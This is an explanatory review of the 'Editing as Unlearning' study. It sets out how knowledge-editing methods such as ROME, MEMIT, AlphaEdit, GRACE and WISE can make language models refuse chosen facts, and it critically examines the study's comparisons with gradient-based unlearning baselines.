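# Knowledge editing as a baseline for unlearning in large language models: the "Editing as Unlearning" study

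## How can a method for changing facts be used to remove them?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer gives chosen information, while the rest of its behaviour stays the same. Knowledge editing means changing what a trained model answers about a chosen fact, without retraining it. Researchers have mostly developed the two separately, with different methods and tests. In *Editing as Unlearning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose using editing methods ("editors") for unlearning. If an editor can make a language model answer a question with a new fact, it can also make the model answer "I don't know". They compare five editors used this way with four dedicated unlearning methods, and report good results for two of the editors, WISE and AlphaEdit.

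The demand for unlearning comes largely from privacy law. European and Californian rules give people a right to ask for the deletion of their personal data, which a language model may have absorbed in training. *TOFU*, an unlearning benchmark by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), describes the typical case as a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article. The developer can delete the article, but a model already trained on it may still answer questions about the person. The cleanest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the article, but hardly anyone can afford to do that for each request. Training Meta's LaMA model took 21 days on 2,048 processors and cost over $2.4 million, according to *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022). Unlearning methods try to reach a similar result by making a small change to the finished model.

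Editing has a more mundane motive: facts go out of date. The conference version of *Editing as Unlearning* (2026) illustrates this with the question "Who is the president of USA?" A model with older training data answers "Joe Biden", and an editor changes the answer to "Donald Trump". An unlearning method such as gradient ascent only pushes the model away from "Joe Biden", and in the illustration what comes out is a meaningless string of characters. Editing as unlearning gives the editor a refusal as its new answer, along the lines of "Sorry, I can't provide the knowledge of USA's president." (A president has no privacy claim here, of course. The question is just easy to follow through the methods.)

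### Three conditions

Here $f_{\Theta}(x)$ is the answer that a model with parameters $\Theta$ gives to question $x$, $\Theta_0$ is the parameters before the change, and $X$ is the list of questions whose answers should change. All three tasks require the model to answer questions outside $X$ as before, so that $f_{\Theta}(x) = f_{\Theta_0}(x)$. They differ only in what they require for questions in $X$, where $y$ is the old answer, $y^*$ a new one and $\emptyset$ a refusal.

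| Task | Condition for $x$ in $X$ | In words | Answer to the example question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | $f_{\Theta}(x) = y^*$ | Output the new answer | Donald Trump |
| Unlearning | $f_{\Theta}(x) \neq y$ | Do not output the old answer | Anything except Joe Biden |
| Editing as unlearning | $f_{\Theta}(x) = \emptyset$ | Output a refusal | "I don't know" |

A model that meets the third condition also meets the second, the unlearning condition. For inputs on the list, it outputs a refusal instead of the old answer, so $f_{\Theta}(x) \neq y$. The two conditions are identical for inputs off the list. But a model can also meet the unlearning condition by outputting gibberish, or through an ordinary edit to any false answer, such as the name of the wrong president. Li and colleagues prefer the refusal because an unlearned model should behave as it would on material it never saw, and chat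 models normally learn to admit ignorance in that situation.

An edited model is not necessarily equivalent to a retrained one. Li and colleagues describe retraining without the forgotten data as the ideal that unlearning should approximate. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), explains that because training involves randomness, exact unlearning requires the unlearned model's parameters to have the same probability distribution as those of a model retrained on the remaining data. An edited model could match a retrained one on a finite set of prompts without meeting this standard.

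The example shows the gap. Suppose the list holds "Who is the president of USA?" but not "Name the current US president." Read literally, the condition for questions off the list then requires the model to keep answering "Joe Biden" to the second wording. Editing researchers want the change to carry over to rewordings, and they test for this separately as "generalization". A retrained model might also not refuse. It could guess a wrong name, or infer the right one from documents that weren't deleted. Its answers to related questions, such as which party holds the presidency, could change as well, whereas all three conditions hold them fixed. The conditions also leave open whether a model that refuses still has the knowledge.

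Maini and colleagues compare the unlearned model directly with the ideal, a model that never learned the facts to be removed. Their benchmark consists of facts about 200 invented authors, which a model can only have learned through a short additional training (finetuning). They finetune a second copy of the model without the authors to be forgotten, then run a statistical test on whether the unlearned model's outputs differ from this copy's. Li and colleagues use simpler measures, which compare the model's answers with the correct ones.

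*Editing as Unlearning* also deals only with single questions and answers, whereas a privacy request normally concerns a person. In *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026) also edit towards "I don't know", but they target everything a model can say about a chosen entity, in any wording.

### ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit: changing the weights

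Three of the five editors rely on the same account of where a language model stores facts. The model processes text through a stack of layers, each containing attention, which moves information between word positions, and a small feed-forward network, or MLP, which works on one position at a time. The last step in the MLP multiplies a vector $k$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give an output $v = Wk$. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat this step as a memory in which the key $k$ encodes a subject, such as the USA, and the value $v$ contains the information retrieved about it.

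Their evidence comes from an experiment on 1,000 factual statements with GPT-2 XL. They added noise to the words naming the subject, so that the model lost the answer, and then restored its internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Restoring MLP outputs at the last word-piece of the subject raised the probability of the right answer by 6.6 percentage points on average at the best layer, compared with 1.6 points for attention outputs at the same position. This supports a special role for the MLPs in the middle layers, though it does not show that a fact is stored in a single layer.

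ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, is the method that Meng and colleagues built on this picture. It edits one fact in three steps.

1. Find the key. The method runs the model on the subject's name with various random texts in front of it, reads off the MLP's internal vector at the end of the name, and takes the average, $k_*$.
2. Find the value. Gradient descent searches for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model produce the new answer. A second term in the objective keeps the model's continuation of "USA is a" close to what it was. It matters because the key stands for the subject alone, so the new value also enters the computation for other questions about the USA.
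3. Write the pair into the matrix. The new matrix $\hat{W}$ must satisfy $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ exactly and should otherwise disturb the stored pairs as little as possible. This problem has a closed solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name. $C$, estimated from Wikipedia, records which directions are common among the keys of ordinary text, and its inverse reduces the change along those directions. For unlearning, only the target in step 2 has to change, to the refusal.

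MEMIT extends this to many facts at once. Thousands of exact constraints would probably conflict or damage the model, as *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains, so MEMIT replaces them with a least-squares compromise. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, collect the new keys as columns of a matrix $K_1$ and the new values in $V_1$. They then look for the matrix with the smallest total squared error over old and new pairs together. The change to $W$ is

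$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1$$

where $R$ is the error of the old weights on the new pairs, and $C_0$ stands for the old keys, again through a sample of text. A weight inside $C_0$ sets how much the old pairs count against the new ones.

MEMIT also spreads its changes over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, these are layers 3 to 8. The method first computes the change needed at layer 8. It then works upwards from layer 3, making one sixth of the required change there, one fifth of what remains at layer 4, and so on, and recomputes the model's activations after each step. With 10,000 edits to GPT-J, Meng and colleagues found that MEMIT produced the new answer in 96.7% of cases, compared with 21.0% for ROME applied to one fact after another. ROME should therefore perform poorly on a long forget list, whatever the target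 answer is.

AlphaEdit changes how the old facts get their protection. In MEMIT the old and the new pairs compete within one sum of errors, and Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, argue that the new pairs tend to win, with damage that builds up over successive edits. Their remedy is to allow only changes that have no effect on the preserved keys. Let $K_0$ hold those keys, typically from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia. A change $\Delta$ leaves all of them alone if $\Delta K_0 = 0$, in which case it lies in what they call the null space of $K_0$. The method computes the principal directions of $K_0K_0^{\top}$, keeps those that the preserved keys do not use, and builds from them a projection matrix $P$. Any change of the form $\Delta P$ then satisfies

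$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

so the outputs for the preserved keys stay as they were. Within this limit AlphaEdit minimizes the error on the new pairs plus a penalty on the size of the change:

$$\|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2$$

A further term protects earlier edits when the edits arrive in sequence.

The guarantee is a little weaker in practice than in theory. Hardly any direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free when its eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the preserved keys use it, is below 0.01. The projection also protects only what the sample covers, and Li and colleagues cut the sample size for this statistic to 1,000 for both MEMIT and AlphaEdit because they had limited computing power.

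### A worked example in two dimensions

Real keys have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show what the projection does. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so the output for each key is the key itself. The preserved key is $(1,0)$, the key to edit is $(1,1)$, and the output $(0,0)$ represents the refusal. The edit must therefore change the output for $(1,1)$ by $(-1,-1)$.

The smallest matrix that does this, and ROME's update if $C$ is the identity, is

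$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

It sends $(1,1)$ to $(0,0)$ as intended. But because the two keys overlap, it also moves the output for the fact to be preserved from $(1,0)$ to $(0.5,-0.5)$, so the model loses part of that fact.

The projection removes the overlap first. The only direction that the preserved key does not use is the second coordinate, so $P$ turns $(1,1)$ into $(0,1)$. The smallest change that works through this direction alone is

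$$\Delta P = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Now $(1,1)$ still goes to $(0,0)$, and $(1,0)$ stays at $(1,0)$.

| Update | Output for preserved key (1,0) | Output for edited key (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Minimum-norm | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
| ROME, with $C$ = diag(9, 1) | (0.9, −0.1) | (0, 0) |
| Projected | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
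| Projected, with AlphaEdit's size penalty | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

In the third row, ROME uses a statistic in which the first coordinate is nine times as common as the second, and most of the damage disappears. In the last row, the penalty in AlphaEdit's objective stops the edit halfway to the refusal. This shortfall is large only because the example uses small numbers, and it shrinks as the free part of the key grows longer. MEMIT produces the same matrix as the plain projection if $(1,0)$ is the only old key and has a weight of one, since one matrix can then satisfy both demands. The methods give different results when the old keys fill nearly all directions. AlphaEdit cannot edit a key that has no free part.

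### GRACE and WISE: leaving the original weights in place

The other two editors leave the original weights unchanged. They come from work on lifelong editing, where corrections keep arriving for as long as the model is in use.

GRACE attaches a lookup table, which Hartvigsen and colleagues call a codebook, to one layer of the model. Each entry has a key (the vector that a question produced just before that layer), a value (a replacement for the layer's output) and a radius. For each new question, GRACE finds the key nearest to the question's vector. If the vector is within that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output at the last position of the prompt. Otherwise the layer runs as usual. Gradient descent trains each value until the model gives the desired answer, here the refusal.

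If a new edit's question is far from all existing keys, the method adds a new entry for it. If the question is near a key with the same target answer, the method widens that key's radius to include it. If the target answers differ, the method shrinks the old radius and adds a new entry, so that the two regions do not overlap. GRACE handles rewording poorly: *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that after 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7B, it scored 0.93 out of 1 on the edited questions but 0.08 on rephrased versions of them.

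WISE, the method in that paper, keeps a second copy of one MLP weight matrix in a middle-to-late layer. The original $W_v$ serves as main memory and the copy $W_{v'}$ as side memory, and all edits go into the copy. For each question the model has to choose between the two. With $a(x)$ for the activations that feed the matrix, Wang and colleagues compute

$$\Delta_{\text{act}}(x) = \| a(x)(W_{v'} - W_v) \|_2$$

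which measures how much the choice of matrix would alter the output for question $x$. Training pushes this number up for edited questions and down for a set of irrelevant ones. The lowest value among the edited questions becomes the threshold: above it the model uses the side memory, and otherwise the main one. To keep many edits from colliding, the method divides them into groups, trains each group on a random subset of the copy's parameters, and merges the results. WISE scored 0.77 on edited and 0.72 on rephrased questions in the test just mentioned, so it gives up some accuracy on the exact wording for far better coverage of other wordings. Zexi Li, the first author of *Editing as Unlearning*, is also a joint first author of WISE.

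Both designs leave the weights that produced "Joe Biden" in place. This is a drawback for unlearning, because anyone who can delete the codebook or switch off the routing gets the old answer back.

### The four unlearning baselines

The dedicated unlearning methods in the comparison all come from Maini and colleagues, and each briefly retrains the model to minimize a modified loss. Let $L(S,w)$ be the usual training loss of a model with weights $w$ on a set $S$ of questions and answers. It is low when the model assigns the given answers high probability. The forget set $S_F$ contains the questions whose answers should disappear, and the retain set $S_R$ contains those whose answers should survive. $S_F^{\text{idk}}$ is the forget set with each answer replaced by "I don't know".

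- Gradient ascent (GA), $-L(S_F,w)$, makes the correct answers on the forget set less and less probable and does nothing else.
- Gradient difference (GD), $-L(S_F,w) + L(S_R,w)$, does the same while it continues ordinary training on the retain set.
- KL minimization (KL), $-L(S_F,w) + \text{KL}_{S_R}(M_{\text{original}} \,\|\, M_{\text{current}})$, also pushes the forget answers away, but holds the model's word-by-word predictions on the retain set close to those of the original model.
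- The method that the study calls DPO, $L(S_R,w) + L(S_F^{\text{idk}},w)$, trains the model to give "I don't know" answers on the forget set and the correct answers on the retain set.

(The appendix of Li and colleagues puts a minus sign into the definition of $L(S_F,w)$ and then subtracts it again for GD and KL. Taken at its word this would train the model on the very answers it should forget, but the accompanying text describes the opposite. The signs above are those of *TOFU*.)

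Going by the formulas, GA is the only one of the four unlearning methods that works without a retain set. Li and colleagues remark that GD and KL need one, which might be unfair to the editing methods. They don't mention DPO there, although its loss in their appendix contains $L(S_R,w)$. The editing methods use no retain questions, but they do use other data: Wikipedia text for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and irrelevant examples for WISE.

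The name "DPO" is misleading. Direct preference optimization normally trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference copy of the model. The formula above has no rejected answer and is ordinary training on refusals plus a retain term. Maini and colleagues tried the original DPO objective, found it unstable, and named their replacement "preference optimization". *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) lists the two as separate baselines, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) tests the original DPO objective on the same benchmark, with and without a retain term. A result for "DPO" in *Editing as Unlearning* is therefore not evidence about DPO itself.

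One of the four baselines, "DPO", has the same goal as the study's editors, which is to produce refusals on the forget set and leave other answers unchanged. Where an editor beats "DPO", the refusal target cannot be the reason, because both have it. The difference must come from how each method changes the model, or from the settings and data it ran with. GA, GD and KL have no target answer, so comparing an editor with them cannot separate the effect of the target from the effect of the method.

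## Did the editors match or beat the unlearning methods?

WISE and AlphaEdit both beat all four unlearning baselines in one of the study's four main settings, pretrained knowledge in Llama2-7B. In each of the other three, at least one baseline beat both editors. These results justify including the two editors in comparisons of unlearning methods, as Li and colleagues recommend, but several of the paper's stronger claims don't match its tables.

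### The experiments

The study covers two kinds of knowledge. For pretrained knowledge, which a model learned in its original training, Li and colleagues took 217 questions about authors and world facts from TOFU, such as "Who wrote 'Pride and Prejudice'?" In the main test, the model had to forget 40 of the answers and keep the other 177. TOFU's own evaluation instead uses its real-world questions to check what a model still knows after it has forgotten the invented authors, as Hossain and Kagal (2025) describe in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*.

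To test forgetting of finetuned knowledge, the researchers used PISTOL, a set of 400 synthetic questions about sales and employment contracts. They finetuned each model on all 400 until it answered perfectly, then had it forget 20 of them, or 40 in an additional test.

The main results cover four settings, with both kinds of knowledge tested in Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. The appendix adds results for a newer model, Llama3.1-8B, but only for pretrained knowledge and four of the nine methods. There are no MEMIT results for Mistral-7B.

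### What the scores measure

The most useful measure is Rouge1, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer. If the correct answer is "Jane Austen", then "Jane Austen wrote it" scores 1 and "Jane Eyre" scores 0.5. A polite refusal and a string of gibberish both score 0, so a broken model looks perfect on the forget set. The damage only becomes visible on the retain set, and for this reason Li and colleagues combine the two:

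$$\text{combined score} = 1 - \text{Rouge1}_{\text{forget}} + \text{Rouge1}_{\text{retain}}$$

The ideal score is 2. An unchanged model scores about 1 because it answers both sets equally well, and a collapsed model also scores about 1 because it answers neither. For pretrained knowledge, the practical maximum is lower, because Llama2-7B had a Rouge1 of 0.82 on these questions before any unlearning and Mistral-7B had 0.86. A perfect method would therefore score about 1.82 on Llama2-7B and 1.86 on Mistral-7B.

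Two further metrics measure how highly the model ranks the tokens (words or word-pieces) of the correct answer. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages one divided by each token's rank. If "Jane" ranks first among the model's predictions and "Austen" fourth, the MRR is (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625. The hit rate is the share of correct tokens that appear in the model's top 100 predictions. Both are low even for models that answer well. With GRACE, Llama2-7B keeps its Rouge1 of 0.82 on the retain set but has a hit rate of only 0.26. Chat models tend to put a name inside a sentence, so the metrics may often score the name at a position where the model is about to produce another word.

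The fourth metric, "Probability", is close to useless here. The main text describes it as the likelihood of the correct answer, but the appendix defines it as the likelihood of the answer the model generates, which measures the model's confidence and has little to do with what it knows. The reported values fit the appendix's definition. After MEMIT, Llama2-7B gets almost none of the questions about pretrained knowledge right, yet its Probability is 0.82 on the forget set and 0.78 on the retain set, the highest values of any method. On PISTOL, the forget and retain values never differ by more than 0.01, even where Rouge1 differs by 0.68.

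### The main comparison

The table gives combined scores calculated from the Rouge1 values. DPO again stands for the study's method of that name, which trains on refusals.

| Knowledge and model | Facts to forget | AlphaEdit | WISE | GD | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, Llama2-7B | 40 | 1.61 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.09 |
| Pretrained, Mistral-7B | 40 | 1.40 | 1.08 | 1.52 | 1.40 |
| Pretrained, Llama3.1-8B | 40 | 1.33 | 1.23 | 0.97 | 1.17 |
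| Finetuned, Llama2-7B | 20 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.55 | 1.68 |
| Finetuned, Mistral-7B | 20 | 1.07 | 1.31 | 1.54 | 1.06 |

Li and colleagues base their overall ranking on a bar chart of these scores that covers only two settings, pretrained knowledge in Llama2-7B and finetuned knowledge in Mistral-7B. They conclude that WISE and AlphaEdit "outperform all the unlearning baselines for pretrained knowledge". This is true of Llama2-7B, but on Mistral-7B, GD comes first, DPO ties with AlphaEdit, and WISE does badly.

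The second half of the conclusion has the same problem. "Editing as Unlearning" states that, for finetuned knowledge, WISE beats DPO and KL, and AlphaEdit beats DPO. That is correct on Mistral-7B, though AlphaEdit's margin is 0.01 and both AlphaEdit and DPO nearly destroy the model's knowledge of the remaining contracts. On Llama2-7B, DPO has the best score of all nine methods and leads both editors by more than 0.4. Even plain gradient ascent (GA), which collapses on pretrained knowledge, beats both editors on the contract questions, with 1.53 on Llama2-7B and 1.49 on Mistral-7B.

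Li and colleagues also state that WISE and AlphaEdit perform consistently well in all settings, which the results for WISE don't support. In Mistral-7B, WISE lowers Rouge1 from 0.86 to 0.13 on the pretrained facts the model should keep. Since WISE leaves the original weights in place, it must have sent most of the retain questions to the side memory, which suggests that the routing failed. On the contract questions in Llama2-7B, WISE instead forgets too little, with a Rouge1 of 0.94 on the retain set but still 0.68 on the forget set.

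The editors do lead on Llama3.1-8B, but not very impressively. AlphaEdit still has a Rouge1 of 0.52 on the facts it should have removed. GD scores 0.97 on the same facts, so it removed practically nothing. This looks more like a training run with the wrong settings than a fair test of the method.

A second ranking in the paper lists the methods that reach the top two on both the forget set and the retain set within a setting. For pretrained knowledge, these are GD, DPO, GRACE and WISE. However, GRACE lowers Rouge1 on the forget set only to 0.65 on Llama2-7B, and on Mistral-7B the value is 0.93, so the model still answers nearly everything. GRACE makes the top two on only one forget-set metric, Probability. This kind of ranking rewards a method that is excellent on one set and useless on the other. It also leaves out AlphaEdit, which has the best combined score on Llama2-7B but comes third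 on the retain set there.

### Pretrained against finetuned knowledge

Li and colleagues infer from these results that editing suits pretrained knowledge and that the unlearning baselines suit finetuned knowledge. They suggest that models may store the two kinds differently. The scores lean that way, but the tests also differ in subject matter (general knowledge versus a narrow set of contracts) and in the size of their forget sets. The baselines also ran with learning rates that the PISTOL team had found to work best on their own data. Li and colleagues list no other rates for the TOFU questions or for Llama3.1-8B. So the baselines may do better on PISTOL simply because their learning rates were tuned for it.

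AlphaEdit's projection protects only what the Wikipedia sample covers, and the invented contracts are not on Wikipedia, which may also explain its results. The additional test with 40 contract facts is consistent with this. In Llama2-7B, AlphaEdit removes all 40, but Rouge1 on the other contract questions falls from 1.00 to 0.01. The same model still scores 0.73 on TOFU's real-world questions, so the damage is mostly limited to the contracts. In Mistral-7B, however, AlphaEdit also lowers the real-world score to 0.02, which the limits of the projection don't explain.

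With 40 contract facts, GD is the only one of the nine methods that works on both models, scoring 1.58 on Llama2-7B and 1.63 on Mistral-7B. WISE scores only 1.12 and 1.09. DPO, which did best on Llama2-7B with 20 facts, collapses on both models.

### Larger forget sets

Li and colleagues varied the number of pretrained facts to forget in Llama2-7B from 20 to 100. The combined scores for up to 80 facts are as follows.

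| Facts to forget | AlphaEdit | WISE | GD | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.55 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 1.22 |
| 40 | 1.61 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.09 |
| 60 | 1.58 | 1.39 | 1.64 | 1.16 |
| 80 | 1.64 | 1.47 | 1.60 | 1.12 |

AlphaEdit improves slightly as the forget set grows, but WISE does not, and GD gains more than either. These results only partly support the claim in "Editing as Unlearning" that the editing methods perform even better on larger forget sets, which the study attributes to WISE and AlphaEdit being designed for continual editing. GD overtakes AlphaEdit at 60 facts and falls just short of it at 80. At 100 facts, GD removes every answer and keeps 0.775 on the retain set. Its combined score of 1.78 is close to the practical maximum, and neither editor comes near it at any size from 20 to 80. The headline comparison uses 40 facts, the size at which GD does worst.

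Part of GD's improvement may come from training on questions that were also in the test. According to the appendix, GD trains on one randomly chosen retain question for each forget question. Each pass through the data therefore covers at most 20 of the 197 remaining questions when there are 20 facts to forget, and up to 100 of 117 when there are 100. The paper says the questions outside the forget set serve as both the retain set and the test set, so GD was probably tested on some of the questions it had trained on. This can't fully explain the improvement, because DPO also trains on retain questions and its retain score does not rise.

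GD's scores also fluctuate (1.44, 1.32, 1.64, 1.60, 1.78). Li and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, so readers can't tell directly how much of this variation is chance. A rough calculation that counts each answer as right or wrong gives a combined score at 40 forgotten facts a standard error of up to 0.09 from the limited number of questions alone. AlphaEdit's lead of 0.29 over GD at 40 facts is probably too large to be due to chance in the questions, but its lead of 0.04 at 80 facts and GD's lead of 0.06 at 60 could easily be. Differences between training runs would add further uncertainty.

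### Query merging

In the main comparison, ROME and MEMIT both collapse on pretrained knowledge. ROME's collapse is in line with earlier work. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested two older models and found that ROME loses earlier edits gradually and then breaks down suddenly, after as few as 100 edits in one sample and as many as 1,000 in another. MEMIT lasted for well over a thousand edits in most cases, and its developers used it for 10,000. It is therefore surprising that 40 edits are enough to ruin Llama2-7B. Li and colleagues ran MEMIT with a reduced sample of Wikipedia text, which may have contributed, but ROME collapsed too, with its default sample.

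Their remedy takes advantage of the refusal target. Ordinary edits each need their own new answer, whereas "I don't know" fits any question. Li and colleagues therefore join several questions into one long query and edit the model to respond to it with a single refusal. They then test the questions one by one. With 80 pretrained facts to forget in Llama2-7B, the combined scores are:

| Questions per query | Number of edits | ROME | MEMIT |
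|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 20 | 1.40 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 16 | 1.62 | 1.65 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.54 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 8 | 1.18 | 1.24 |

With one or two questions per query, there are too many edits and the model collapses. With ten, the model does not collapse but keeps most of the facts, with Rouge1 on the forget set back up to about 0.6 for both methods. Five questions per query gives the best results.

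Li and colleagues explain the gain by the smaller number of edits, but judging by their own figures, something else also seems to be involved. When they used MEMIT to remove 20 facts with 20 separate edits, Rouge1 on the retain set fell to 0.21. With 20 edits that each joined four questions, it was 0.71. For ROME, the two values were 0.27 and 0.42. An edit on a joined query thus seems to do less damage than an edit on a single question, even though it removes more facts, and the reason is not obvious. ROME also needs a subject's name to calculate its key, and the paper does not specify which of the five subjects in a joined query is used.

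Merging clearly improves both methods, but the evidence that they then surpass all the unlearning baselines is much weaker. ROME scores 1.62 against 1.60 for GD, and MEMIT's lead is 0.05. Li and colleagues tried five ways of grouping the questions and compared the best one with GD, for which they ran no similar search. They also tested merging only on pretrained knowledge in one model.

### The choice of baselines

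Some features of the set-up favour the unlearning methods. No editor uses the retain set. The editors also ran almost entirely on the default settings of EasyEdit, a knowledge-editing package, which were not chosen with refusals in mind. The smaller Wikipedia sample may have hurt the performance of AlphaEdit as well as MEMIT.

The four baselines are weak. They come from the TOFU paper, which dates from January 2024, and stronger methods appeared soon afterwards. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a modified form of gradient ascent designed to avoid the collapse that GA suffers here. RMU, as Hossain and Kagal describe it, combines a forget loss and a retain loss to degrade hazardous knowledge selectively. Li and colleagues cite the paper that introduced RMU as an example of unlearning research that leaves out editing methods, but they leave RMU out of their own comparison. They also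 cite but don't test LUNAR, a 2025 unlearning method that redirects a model's internal activations, even though four of them (Shen, Qiu, Kurmanji and Lane) had developed it.

Li and colleagues had time to add some of these. The study first appeared in May 2025 and is listed on the NeurIPS 2025 conference website. When they published it on 14 March 2026, in the AAAI conference's special track on AI alignment, it had the same four baselines and the same numbers in the main table.

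The authors have ties to both sides of the comparison. Zexi Li co-authored WISE, and Qiu, Shen and Lane helped create PISTOL, which supplied the contract questions and the code for the unlearning methods. WISE does worse than GD on the PISTOL dataset in both models, so there is no sign that these ties biased the published numbers towards the editors. The ties matter more for the summary, where WISE appears as a consistently good method despite its failure on Mistral-7B.

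## What do the refusals look like, and is the knowledge still in the model?

Rouge1 doesn't distinguish refusals from gibberish, so the scores alone don't show what the models reply. Li and colleagues print some of Llama2-7B's answers to the question "Who wrote 'Pride and Prejudice'?" After GD, the model still names Jane Austen and adds a birth date that is 23 years too early. After AlphaEdit, it replies "204 years ago," which was the novel's age in 2017. This reply counts as a success because it omits Austen's name, but it is useless. After WISE, the model replies "I don't have an answer to that," which is what editing as unlearning aims for.

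AlphaEdit had the same kind of target as WISE, so a refusal target does not guarantee a refusal. AlphaEdit may move the model's internal output far enough to lose the old answer without reaching the new one, as in the last row of the two-dimensional example.

### Refusals written for each question

Li and colleagues attribute the poor answers to the target responses used in editing. In the main tests, the editors used random sentences from a stock of generic "I don't know" answers. The "self-improvement pipeline" replaces these with refusals that fit each question. Before any editing, the researchers prompt the model to write, for each question on the forget list, an answer that shows no knowledge, mentions what the question was about and does not mislead. The prompt contains three examples, including "Sorry, I have no knowledge about the author name of Harry Potter." The editor then uses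 the model's refusals as targets, with no change to the editing algorithm.

With the new targets, both editors made the model refuse the Austen question and mention the book in its refusal. With one editor, the model replied that it had no access to information about the book's author. With the other, it apologized that it could not provide "information or recommendations" on the book, which refuses a slightly different request.

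Twenty people aged 21 to 32, all with at least a bachelor's degree, rated the answers. They first decided whether the model had forgotten the fact. If it had, they scored the answer from 1 to 5 on both trustworthiness (nothing invented, inappropriate or confusing) and "semantic entailment" (the refusal shows an understanding of the question). The table gives the average scores. The values before the pipeline are calculated from the changes that Li and colleagues report.

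| Method | Trustworthiness before | Trustworthiness after | Entailment before | Entailment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | 3.16 | 2.93 | 2.82 | 3.21 |
| DPO | 2.56 | not applied | 2.38 | not applied |
| AlphaEdit | 1.88 | 2.01 | 1.89 | 2.12 |
| GD | 1.55 | not applied | 1.73 | not applied |

Only WISE's ratings support the abstract's claim that both WISE and AlphaEdit excel at "human-aligned refusal answers". AlphaEdit stays below DPO on both measures even with the pipeline. WISE already led without the pipeline, and its trustworthiness fell slightly when the pipeline was added, which Li and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They also describe WISE's advantage as dominant, which is generous for averages around the middle of a five-point scale.

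DPO also trains on refusals, so it could have used the tailored ones just as easily, but Li and colleagues did not try this. When both methods use generic refusals, WISE leads DPO by 0.44 points in entailment. After the pipeline, the lead is 0.83, but WISE then uses tailored refusals while DPO still uses generic ones.

The ratings also exclude every answer that a participant judged not forgotten, which is reasonable because those answers contain no refusal to rate. But a method could reveal half the facts, refuse well on the rest and still get high ratings. Li and colleagues do not report how many answers were excluded for each method. Those counts matter for WISE, because the pipeline made it forget less. The next table gives Rouge1 for Llama2-7B.

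| Questions | WISE before | WISE after | AlphaEdit before | AlphaEdit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set, original wording (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Forget set, rephrased (lower is better) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Retain set (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The "before" values are identical to those from the earlier runs with 20 facts to forget, so each fact accounts for 0.05 of a score. WISE's improvement on rephrased questions is therefore equivalent to one and a half facts, and its loss on the original questions is equivalent to four. The improvement is shown in a chart in the main text, but the loss appears only in an appendix table. WISE's combined score falls from 1.45 to 1.30.

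Perhaps WISE's Rouge1 rose because twenty different refusals are harder to fit into its side memory than a few stock sentences. Longer refusals might also raise Rouge1 if they share words with the correct answer, but that is unlikely to be the main reason, because AlphaEdit had the same kind of target and its score did not rise. For AlphaEdit, the pipeline lowers the combined score by only 0.03 and halves Rouge1 on rephrased questions.

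### Rephrased questions

A larger rephrasing test used the 40 pretrained facts from the main comparison, without the pipeline. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the forget questions and put the new versions to Llama2-7B. Four of the nine methods had already collapsed and scored about zero on any wording. These are the Rouge1 values for the other five:

| Method | Original wording | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|
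| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| GD | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.80 |

AlphaEdit holds up best under rewording. GRACE returns almost to the unedited model's 0.82. Surprisingly, WISE loses more than any other method, although its developers designed it to handle rewording and it did so in their own tests. The routing is probably the weak point again, since it may send reworded questions to the main memory, which gives the old answer.

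ROME and MEMIT do even better than AlphaEdit when query merging keeps them from collapsing. With 80 facts to forget and five questions per query, they score 0.03 and 0.04 on the rephrased questions.

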